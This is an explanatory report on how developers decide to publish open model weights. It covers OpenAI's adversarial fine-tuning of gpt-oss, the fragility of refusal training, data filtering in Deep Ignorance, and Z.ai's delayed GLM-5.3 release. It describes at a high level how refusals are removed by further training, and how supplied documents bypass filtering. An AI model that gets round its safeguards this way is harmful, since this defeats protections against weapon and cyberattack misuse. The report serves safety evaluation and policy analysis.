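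Muse Spark Open is based on the next version, 1.2, so its rating before safeguards is unlikely to have been lower. To publish the weights under the April rules, Meta would have had to show that the risk was moderate or lower even if attackers trained the model further. The two main ways it could have done so were to filter the training data so well that the model could not help much with a weapon even after someone removed its refusals, or to make the refusals so hard to remove that few attackers could manage it.

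In its announcement, Meta mentioned only the extra safety training. The strong safeguards it reported could disappear once someone fine-tunes the model. Meta also wanted people to fine-tune it. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced ready-made tools for training the model further, which would also help someone remove its refusals.

The announcement did not give the model's level before safeguards, its residual risk, or any scores on dangerous tasks. Even if the model card and the full report show a high refusal rate, the most important result to look for in them is how much the model could help an attacker after Meta had trained it on dangerous subjects.

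## How do developers test what others could turn a published model into?

Many developers of open models test only the version they publish. They send it dangerous requests and report how often it refuses. This reveals little about what the model could do after someone trains it further. OpenAI found a large difference when it tested its open model gpt-oss in 2025. On a set of written questions about making biological weapons, the version it planned to publish scored about zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and that copy scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

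A developer that wants to publish a model's weights has to estimate the most dangerous version a capable outsider could make. Outsiders can remove the model's refusals, but they can also train it to become better at something dangerous, and they may do this without meaning harm. For example, a company that trains a model to find bugs in its own software also makes it better at finding bugs in other people's software.

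Few developers have published such an estimate. In 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. Meta promised similar tests in its April 2026 framework.

### OpenAI's delayed open model

OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's open models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In March he announced that OpenAI would release an open model, according to Fortune (2025).

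OpenAI then delayed the model twice. Altman attributed the first delay to research rather than safety, saying that the researchers had done "something amazing" and needed more time (Tech.co, *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*). In July he said that more safety tests were necessary (heise online, *OpenAI publishes new open models*). OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. The larger one later reached more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

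### The attacker OpenAI imagined

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss model. OpenAI assumed an attacker who knows how to train AI models, has good tools, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing. This attacker can improve gpt-oss but cannot train an equally good model from scratch.

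The researchers then acted as attackers, using OpenAI's best training tools. They made one version that hardly ever refused an unsafe request and answered general science questions about as well as before. They also made versions that specialised in biology and in hacking. OpenAI kept all of these private. Its safety framework covers a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research, but the researchers left this out because gpt-oss was far from good enough at it to be dangerous.

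The researchers wanted to know whether any version would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. Having novices make a weapon as a test would be wrong, so the researchers mostly used harmless substitutes, such as questions about why a laboratory experiment had failed.

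They also compared the altered gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. If gpt-oss could do no better than o3 even after hostile training, it was probably below High too. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, because a determined user can sometimes get around a hosted model's refusals. They also compared the altered gpt-oss with the Chinese open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

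### Results in biology and hacking

The table shows the results for the version trained for biology. The last row comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks and ran its own tests with OpenAI.

| Test | What the model had to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
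| ProtocolQA | Find mistakes in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long-form questions | Write answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in procedures that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Answer questions about pathogens, virology and molecular biology | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

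The altered model did well on written knowledge but poorly on practical laboratory problems. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model scored below the median human expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. This matters because a novice with a good textbook is more likely to get stuck on a failed experiment than on a missing fact.

The comparison gave gpt-oss an advantage over the other open models. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss for the task and let it search the web, but it tested the rivals without web search and did not have the capacity to train every one of them in the same way. If a rival still did just as well, OpenAI could be fairly confident that gpt-oss added little danger. But the rivals' scores understate how dangerous they could become if an attacker trained them in the same way and gave them web search.

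To test hacking ability, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 puzzles like those in Meta's tests, then tried it on harder puzzles meant for professionals. The retrained model did slightly better than the original, though within the margin of error, and scored 3 percentage points below o3. OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack, and no model succeeded in any of them without hints.

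The extra training helped less with hacking than with biology, partly because the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Searching the web also helped little. Most failures came from general weaknesses. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too soon.

### From scores to a decision

To decide whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could train it to reach High in biology or hacking, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models can do in dangerous areas of biology. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not train the model to that level. From the comparison with other open models, OpenAI concluded that a significant advance was unlikely.

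OpenAI did not say what it would have done if the results had been different. If gpt-oss had reached High, the company would presumably have had to keep it closed, because its framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk from such models, and few safeguards still work once a model is published. It is less clear what OpenAI would have done with a model that was below High but well ahead of other open models. Wallace and colleagues wrote only that their findings "contributed to" the decision. In the conference version of the paper (Wallace et al., 2026), they wrote instead that the findings led them to believe the release would do limited new harm.

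The answer to the second question depended partly on timing, because the same weights would have been a bigger advance if OpenAI had published them before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss was generally better. The two newer models came out while OpenAI was still testing, and they were good enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out.

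Wallace and colleagues warned against relying on the second question alone, because many small advances can add up to a dangerous one. The four sizes of GPT-2 raised the same problem. Asking the first question as well guards against this, because its threshold stays the same whatever competitors publish.

OpenAI also asked SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that tests AI models) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. These outside reviewers saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as very urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory mistakes and created a new test with procedures that a model could not have seen online.

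OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to give the model several attempts at each step in every test and let it choose the best one, which might have raised its scores. OpenAI had tried this on some of the hacking tests and expected little benefit from doing it in all the tests. The reviewers could improve the method but had no say in whether OpenAI released the model.

### How long does the estimate last?

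An estimate of the worst case depends on the attacker the developer assumes. Zhang argues that developers usually leave this vague, and suggests that before testing they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues were clear about skill and money but did not say how long their attacker would keep trying.

A government could spend far more than a few million dollars, but a government that rich could probably train its own model or get hold of a better one, so gpt-oss would make less difference to it. A novice could not have done most of what OpenAI's researchers did, but could download a version that someone more skilled has altered, so the test isn't too strict.

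The bigger problem is that people can get more out of the same weights as their tools improve. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a web browser and a command line, but they noted that other researchers got better results from systems in which several copies of a model divide up a task. Someone could build a better system like this in 2027 and run a model from 2025 in it. They might also train the model on the dangerous material that OpenAI removed from its original training data, a step Wallace and colleagues did not try.

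Cheaper computing has a similar effect. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Defenders would probably notice an attacker who failed that often on a live network. But someone looking for flaws in publicly available code can try as often as they like in private, which becomes more practical as computing gets cheaper.

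Tests like these are therefore better at revealing danger than ruling it out. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in 2026 that current tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but "cannot show that it is safe". A developer can allow for this limitation by publishing only models that score well below its threshold.

The altered version of gpt-oss may have been only a little below the level of biology capability at which OpenAI requires extra protection. SecureBio found that it was about as capable as o3. In July 2025, a month before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI had decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT agent, a closed product newer than o3, as having reached that level, which it calls High.

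In 2025 models were much further below the risk threshold in hacking, but they have improved a great deal since. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its closed model Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A year earlier, no model had got through OpenAI's simulated networks unaided.

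Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed models. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking and o3 are all old models now, so the finding that gpt-oss added little in August 2025 gives almost no information about a model published today. Wallace and colleagues expected this and warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

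OpenAI does not seem to have repeated the test on a new general-purpose open model. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content, but it adapted these from gpt-oss, so an attacker could probably do about as much with them as with the originals. In August 2026 the company was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate the speed of a new chip, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, and its list of releases for September to early November 2026 includes no successor to gpt-oss. The one company known to have published such a test has therefore had little occasion to repeat it, while other companies have published much stronger models.

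### Why refusals don't last

If an altered model turns out to be too dangerous, the developer can keep the original closed or look for safeguards that are harder to remove. The usual method, teaching a finished model to refuse, leaves most of what it knows in the weights, and a little more training can make that knowledge accessible again.

Researchers often measure a safeguard's durability by how many training steps it takes to undo it. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and a program adjusts its weights slightly. According to Casper and colleagues, dozens of steps are consistently enough for attackers to undo even the best methods for making a finished model refuse requests or forget information.

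Some researchers have designed training methods to resist tampering. They often report that their safeguards survive training on thousands of examples, but when others have attacked them, the best have lasted only a few hundred training steps. Researchers tend to test a defence against the attacks they built it for, which helps explain the difference. The methods that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

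Several studies from 2026 give little reason to expect a quick solution. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that recent defences against hostile training also fail against other known kinds of attack that the defences' inventors had not considered. A combination of two defences did better than the others.

Defences are hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and different measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a shared set of tests and used it to try nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. A developer could run such tests before each release and report results that others can compare. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it remains uncertain how well any of these safeguards would work against real attackers.

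### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Another approach is to stop the model from learning dangerous material. An attacker can uncover knowledge that a model has been trained to hide, but has to supply any knowledge the model never had. The best-known test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute.

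They built a filter with two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for terms related to biological threats, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. A small language model then classified the rest by whether they were about dangerous topics. A news story about a disease outbreak, for example, might be flagged by the first stage but kept by the second. The filter added less than 1% to the computing needed to train the model.

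The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on all of the data and others on filtered versions. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list had caught. This removed about 8% of the main training data, including a good deal of harmless biology.

The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model did not see the answers side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, they did about as well as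 the unfiltered model.

The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on scientific papers about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either. The same harmless training quickly undid a leading method that scrambles how a finished model handles dangerous topics.

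The attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run many thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good material to train on. The test and the collection of papers they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and those were relatively harmless substitutes for truly dangerous information. An attacker would need expert help to assemble the dangerous information, but anyone who had assembled it could reuse it on every open model that came out.

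### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had also removed some harmful material about weapons from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several collections related to biology. To see whether this had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full amount of biology text. They trained both models to stop refusing requests. The two did about equally well on the biology tests, so reducing the biology text had made no visible difference.

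The two results are probably compatible. A model will still learn an important fact that appears 50 times in its training data instead of 100, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. Their models were also far smaller and fairly poor at biology to begin with. A larger model learns more from each document and may be able to infer missing facts from the ones it has. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows yet whether large models need much stricter filters. Developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters for others to find out.

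Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. It can keep a model from learning a whole area of science, but it has not reliably prevented abusive language or made models refuse harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because dangerous scientific knowledge depends on precise facts that appear in few documents. A model can insult someone without knowing any rare facts, and it may need to have seen insults to recognise and avoid them.

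### When the user supplies the information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone gives it the right document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models could answer them well when the summary was included. This is a serious limit of filtering because many models can now search the web and read what they find.

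Adding the method that scrambles dangerous topics made the models worse at using the summaries, so each safeguard made up for some of the other's weaknesses. But no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text.

A model probably adds little for a person who can already find the right paper, if the question is simple and the paper's summary answers it. It might add more in a long project, by helping the person find the right papers, understand them and notice which ones contradict each other. Human experts search better than beginners because they know what to look for, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a worse research assistant even with access to the whole internet, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

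Filtering training data may help least in cybersecurity. A model learns to break into software from much of the same material that teaches it to write and repair software, which customers want open models to do. Virology is much easier to remove, because few customers will notice its absence from a model used mostly for office work.

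## How have Chinese developers decided when to publish weights?

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so their decisions largely determine what the public can download. They usually put a model's weights online on the day they announce it, or within a week, under a licence with few conditions. But in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of a new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks. It had trained the model to write better code and found that it had also become much better at attacking software.

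### Weights first, safety results later

DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day it announced the model. It used the MIT licence, a standard software licence that lets people do almost anything with the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. Alibaba also published the weights of its Qwen3 models on the day it announced them that April, under the similar Apache 2.0 licence, and Moonshot did so with Kimi K2 in July. Moonshot used the MIT text but added a condition, unrelated to safety, that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name.

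Safety information could come long after the weights. DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1 appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, almost eight months after the model's release. Tse and colleagues praise this kind of peer review, but they also cite the paper's warning that a reasoning model's better reasoning makes misuse more practical once someone gets around its refusals. By September, DeepSeek could no longer respond to such a finding by withholding the weights.

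Outsiders can do some of the testing once they have the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 (吕, 2026, *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*). That month the American and British government AI institutes jointly tested its hacking ability on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Kimi K3 never made the target run code of the attacker's choice, which is the most severe outcome. The most capable closed models did so an average of 20 times with their safeguards off.

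Z.ai followed the usual pattern with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Subscribers to its coding service got the model on 13 June, according to Dataconomy, and Z.ai created the page for the weights on 16 June, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Z.ai advertised the MIT licence as having "no regional limits". It had a commercial reason to hurry, because Anthropic had just suspended its flagship models, citing an American export control order. The South China Morning Post described Chinese companies as trying to win users who wanted an alternative to Western models.

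Nine days after Z.ai created that page, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had tested GLM-5.2 and found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws in code. These results came too late to be a reason for withholding the model.

### A coding model that learned to attack

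GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains come from longer and more varied training on top of that base. The model attempts a task in a simulated workspace, another program grades the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make behaviour that earned a good grade more likely.

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes an "Emergent Cyber Capability" that developed faster than the company expected. "Emergent" is a little misleading, because Z.ai had deliberately included training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Z.ai had not expected the model to improve so much at the next step, turning a flaw into a working attack.

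The table gives Z.ai's figures. In their Reuters report on the launch, Baptista and Chen attributed the scores in the last column to Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use. But the model card lists the same scores under Fable 5, the version with cybersecurity safeguards.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% |
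| ExploitBench: progress towards a working attack | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in two hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 36 | 181 |
| ExploitGym: attacks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 |

GLM-5.3's lead over Anthropic's model at finding flaws is too small to mean much. Z.ai tried each of the 1,507 CyberGym tasks once, and a score of 84.5% on that many tasks has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points:

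√(0.845 × 0.155 / 1,507) ≈ 0.009

The lead is 0.7 points, so the two models are effectively tied.

ExploitBench gives partial credit, so GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% does not mean that it broke into half of its targets. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in Z.ai's table, but it never achieved the most severe kind of attack in the government test.

The ExploitGym comparison with Kimi K3 depends on how Z.ai counted time. It adjusted the time limits for each model's usual speed, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. This seems to mean that GLM-5.3 could write about 830,000 tokens in two hours, roughly as many as Kimi K3 could in six. If so, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attacks to Kimi K3's 70 with roughly equal numbers of tokens, a clear lead but much smaller than the threefold one in the two-hour row. The analysis *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian IT company noze, interprets the adjustment as giving every model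 the same number of tokens, in which case the threefold difference is already an equal-token comparison.

Two of Z.ai's rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell closed models, took the results seriously. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to it and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Anthropic later singled out GLM-5.3 in a report for its stronger cyber abilities, according to 证券时报's *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*.

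### Two weeks in August

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. At first only selected partners could use the model. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason to delay weights before. OpenAI had cited safety when it delayed GPT-2's weights for nine months in 2019.

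| Date in August 2026 | What Z.ai opened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | GLM-5.3 for selected partners |
| 19 August | GLM-5.3 for customers, through an API |
| By 27 August | Weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash |
| 28 August | Weights of GLM-5.3 |

The API date comes from 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026), which also reported that the weights would follow on Friday, 28 August. Z.ai announced their release on the evening of the 28th, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), and Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the same date. noze dates the release to 25 August. Z.ai may have created the page for the weights that day and opened it to the public later.

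The hold did not apply to GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters to the main model's 753 billion. People had been trying Flash under the name Ox Alpha, and Z.ai published the weights when it revealed that it had made the model, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). By 2 September, Flash had 441,348 downloads and the main model had 94,403.

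Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also said a "trusted access" programme would limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users. Of these measures, only the refusal training would carry over to published weights. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

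GLM-5.3 also came with a new licence, which noze found almost identical to the MIT text except for one clause. Under that clause, a company that sells access to models, and whose corporate group has more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months, must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use of the model. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Companies that only build GLM-5.3 into their own products don't need a review.

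Reviewing hosts makes some sense, because a host can watch for abuse. But this clause covers only giants such as Amazon and Microsoft, which already have large security teams, and exempts small hosts, even those with no monitoring. It may strengthen Z.ai's bargaining position with the big cloud companies more than it improves safety.

### What could two weeks of testing change?

Two weeks is long enough to train a model to refuse more requests, and some early users did complain that GLM-5.3 refused more than GLM-5.2. But people with the weights can quickly undo such training. Removing the model's hacking skill would have taken longer, because Z.ai would have had to repeat much of the training without the security tasks. Even then, the model might still have learned a good deal about attacks from working on ordinary code.

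Z.ai could also have used the time to measure the worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, by training a private copy of the model to carry out cyberattacks and testing how capable it became. The *GLM-5.3* model card gives cyber scores only for the published model. It doesn't include refusal rates, results for a copy trained to attack, or findings from the two-week review.

Z.ai could in principle have cancelled the release over a bad test result. But it had told the public when to expect the weights before it finished testing, so cancelling would have meant breaking a promise to its users. In Seoul in 2024, under its older name Zhipu, the company had promised to set thresholds for withholding a model. The model card mentions none, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

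The delay was probably most useful because it gave defenders time. Since GLM-5.2, Z.ai had been working with more than ten security teams, from Tsinghua University, Tencent and elsewhere, to look for flaws in real software. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and rated 1,097 of them medium or high risk, according to 吕. Z.ai reported flaws to China's national vulnerability databases and launched a public ledger of them, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open source projects for free.

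This does help, but programmers then have to write the fixes and users have to install them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Defenders who first got GLM-5.3 on 14 August had two weeks before attackers could download it too.

### The framework of November 2026

Three months later, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, by Tse and colleagues. It consists of recommendations to developers of the most capable open models and does not commit Z.ai to anything. They judge a release along four dimensions:

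- **Deployment environment:** where the model runs and who supervises it.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and the model's own faults.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without additional safeguards, especially any ability that is now the main obstacle to an attack.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

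The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much danger a society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more danger than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a formula, so two careful developers could reach different answers about the same model.

They distinguish four sources of threat: ordinary users, skilled developers with a single powerful machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI company. Publishing weights gives all four groups access at once, since ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered.

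This is one reason they want lower thresholds for open weights. Suppose that 1,000 people want a model's help to break into hospital networks, and that the model is good enough for all of them to succeed. If it runs only on the developer's servers, filters and account checks might stop 950 of them, leaving 50. If the developer publishes the weights, those checks no longer apply and all 1,000 can succeed. To keep the number at 50, the developer could publish only a model so much weaker that it would help just 1 in 20 of them succeed. Tse and colleagues add that developers might be able to raise the thresholds over time if the community gets good at finding and fixing problems.

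Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. They write that the same model can be acceptable or not depending on "the receiving society". But a developer can't publish weights only for countries with good defences. A cautious developer would presumably have to consider the least prepared countries, which could rule out many releases that a rich country would accept.

The developer uses this judgement to put the model in one of three zones.

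| Zone | What the developer has concluded | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped of safeguards or trained for misuse | Publishes the full weights, with documentation, and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting websites take protective measures | Widens access in stages, approves users individually, or hosts the model while it evaluates whether to publish the weights |
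| Red | The model crosses a red line for a danger such as cyberattacks or biological weapons | Suspends or postpones the release |

If a model turns out to belong in the red zone only after publication, hosting websites and defenders have to limit the harm.

### Which zone was GLM-5.3 in?

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a suitable way to release a model, but they don't assign it to a zone. They write that Z.ai published the weights only once the safety evaluations were complete. Their source is Z.ai's announcement of 14 August, two weeks before the weights came out, so it is evidence of what Z.ai planned, not of the results of the evaluations. Three of the contributors work for Z.ai.

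In this author's classification, the deployment environment was fairly safe until 28 August, because GLM-5.3 ran in controlled settings where Z.ai could watch its partners and customers. After that it could run on anyone's machines. Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 GB of memory, far more than an ordinary PC has, so most hobbyists can't run it at home. But a company or a criminal group can rent big enough machines.

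The model's enabling capability is high but uncertain. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could train it to do, and Z.ai's published scores show only a lower limit on that. Resilience had improved slightly because Z.ai's partners had already reported flaws. Defenders can also use the model, as Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 after a break-in.

All this puts GLM-5.3 in the yellow zone on 14 August, unless it had crossed one of the red lines for cyberattacks in a companion framework from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab. Z.ai then did much of what the framework recommends for yellow models. The full release on 28 August is harder to justify, because a green rating requires the risk to be acceptable even from versions that people have trained for misuse, and Z.ai's model card reports no test of such a version.

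Z.ai may have run that test during the two weeks and got a reassuring result. Or it may have considered a staged release sufficient for a yellow model, even if the last stage is publishing everything. A yellow rating could then delay publication but not prevent it. The framework's wording allows this reading, because it lists staged release as an option for yellow models and doesn't require them to become green before the final stage.

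### Why the framework leaves out loss of control

The framework covers misuse and accidents but not the risk of people losing control of an AI system. Tse and colleagues explain this omission by saying there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk more than releasing a closed model does. They intend to add the risk if such evidence appears.

This is a reasonable view of the causes, because any tendency a model has to deceive people comes from its training and is there no matter who holds the weights. Publishing the weights also lets more researchers look for that tendency. But the argument doesn't account for the difference in remedies, since nobody can shut down every copy of a published model that starts to act against its users' wishes. Meta's framework, by contrast, covers loss of control for both open and closed models.

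### What the Chinese government asks for

The Chinese government has encouraged open weights and has said little about when to withhold them. Its 2023 rules on generative AI cover services that companies offer to the public in China, such as hosted chatbots, but don't clearly apply to weights posted on an American website.

The most relevant official advice comes from TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. Its AI Safety Governance Framework reached version 3.0 in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee advises model developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and their security responsibilities, and state which uses they prohibit. A developer could follow all of this advice and still publish a dangerous model. GLM-5.3's licence sets almost no conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the advice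 to state prohibited uses.

Officials have also celebrated particular releases. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* pointed out that anyone could download the weights and use them commercially. 北京日报's *北京自研大模型网络安全能力实现重大突破* (2026), an article in the official Beijing newspaper, presented GLM-5.3 as a way to protect digital infrastructure and quoted a Z.ai manager as saying that only those who master such technology themselves can defend their systems. Someone who sees an open model as part of national defence has little reason to ask for a long delay before its release.

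### Are Chinese companies closing their best models?

There are some signs that Chinese developers are becoming less open with their models. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models but kept those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in September 2025, on its own servers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the plain MIT licence but GLM-5.3 under a licence with a condition, and it reserved some functions of its hosted service for verified users.

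Money may push Chinese developers further, because they now want to earn more from hosting, and anyone can host a published model and undercut the company that made it. 吕 reports that the average price of output from Chinese models rose from about 12 yuan per million tokens in early 2025 to about 22 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. In August DeepSeek raised its peak price for V4-Pro from 6 yuan to 27. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted by eWeek considered Z.ai's business "completely unsustainable" and expected its losses to grow.

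A company that offers a model through its own service benefits from delaying the weights, even if it does so only for safety. For nine days in August, customers who wanted GLM-5.3 had to use a service that Z.ai controlled. If other Chinese developers start to hold back weights, they will have the same incentive to prolong the delay, and outsiders will need to see the test results to know whether safety required it.

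## What do companies do with models they will not open?

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. American companies usually keep the weights of their best models private until they have something better, and often for good. Some publish a smaller or older model instead, as Google does with Gemma and xAI does with Grok. Meta did the same in October 2026, when it opened a version of Muse Spark and kept Muse Wonder closed. A company can also let approved users work with a model it considers too dangerous for the general public. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was better than all but the most skilled people at breaking into software.

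### Gemma, the smaller Gemini

Google sells access to its main Gemini models and publishes the weights of smaller models called Gemma. It introduced Gemma in February 2024 with models of 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and said it had built them from the same research and technology as Gemini. The largest Gemma 3 model, from March 2025, has 27 billion parameters, and the largest Gemma 4 model, from April 2026, has 31 billion. Models of this size suit people who want to work offline or keep their data on their own machines. Google probably loses little business by releasing them, since customers with harder tasks still need Gemini.

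When Google released Gemma 3, it said that thorough tests of a more capable model often help in assessing a less capable one. If Gemini can't help someone make a weapon, a weaker model built in the same way probably can't either. This reasoning works only if the weaker model is still weaker after a hostile user has trained it further. Because Gemma 3 had become better at science, Google also tested whether it could help people create harmful substances, and concluded that the risk was low.

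Small models also improve quickly. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation from a larger model, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer, so a better large model leads to a better small one. Google reported that people comparing replies side by side preferred Gemma 3 to Llama 3.1 405B, which was 15 times as large and less than eight months old. A policy of publishing only small models therefore sets no fixed limit on what the published models can do.

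### Grok, one version behind

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes older models. Musk announced on 11 March 2024 that xAI would open its first model, Grok-1, that week. He had sued OpenAI less than two weeks earlier, partly for giving up on openness. The weights came out on 17 March under the Apache 2.0 licence, eleven days before xAI announced the next version.

At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, Musk said that xAI would open each version once the next was fully out. It would open Grok 2 when Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. xAI published Grok 2 on 23 August 2025, six months after the promise and a year after the model's launch. By then xAI had released Grok 4, so the published model was two generations behind. Its licence was also stricter than Grok-1's, and forbade people to use the model to train other models. Musk said that Grok 3 would follow in about six months,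 when it too would be a year old.

### Is last year's model safe?

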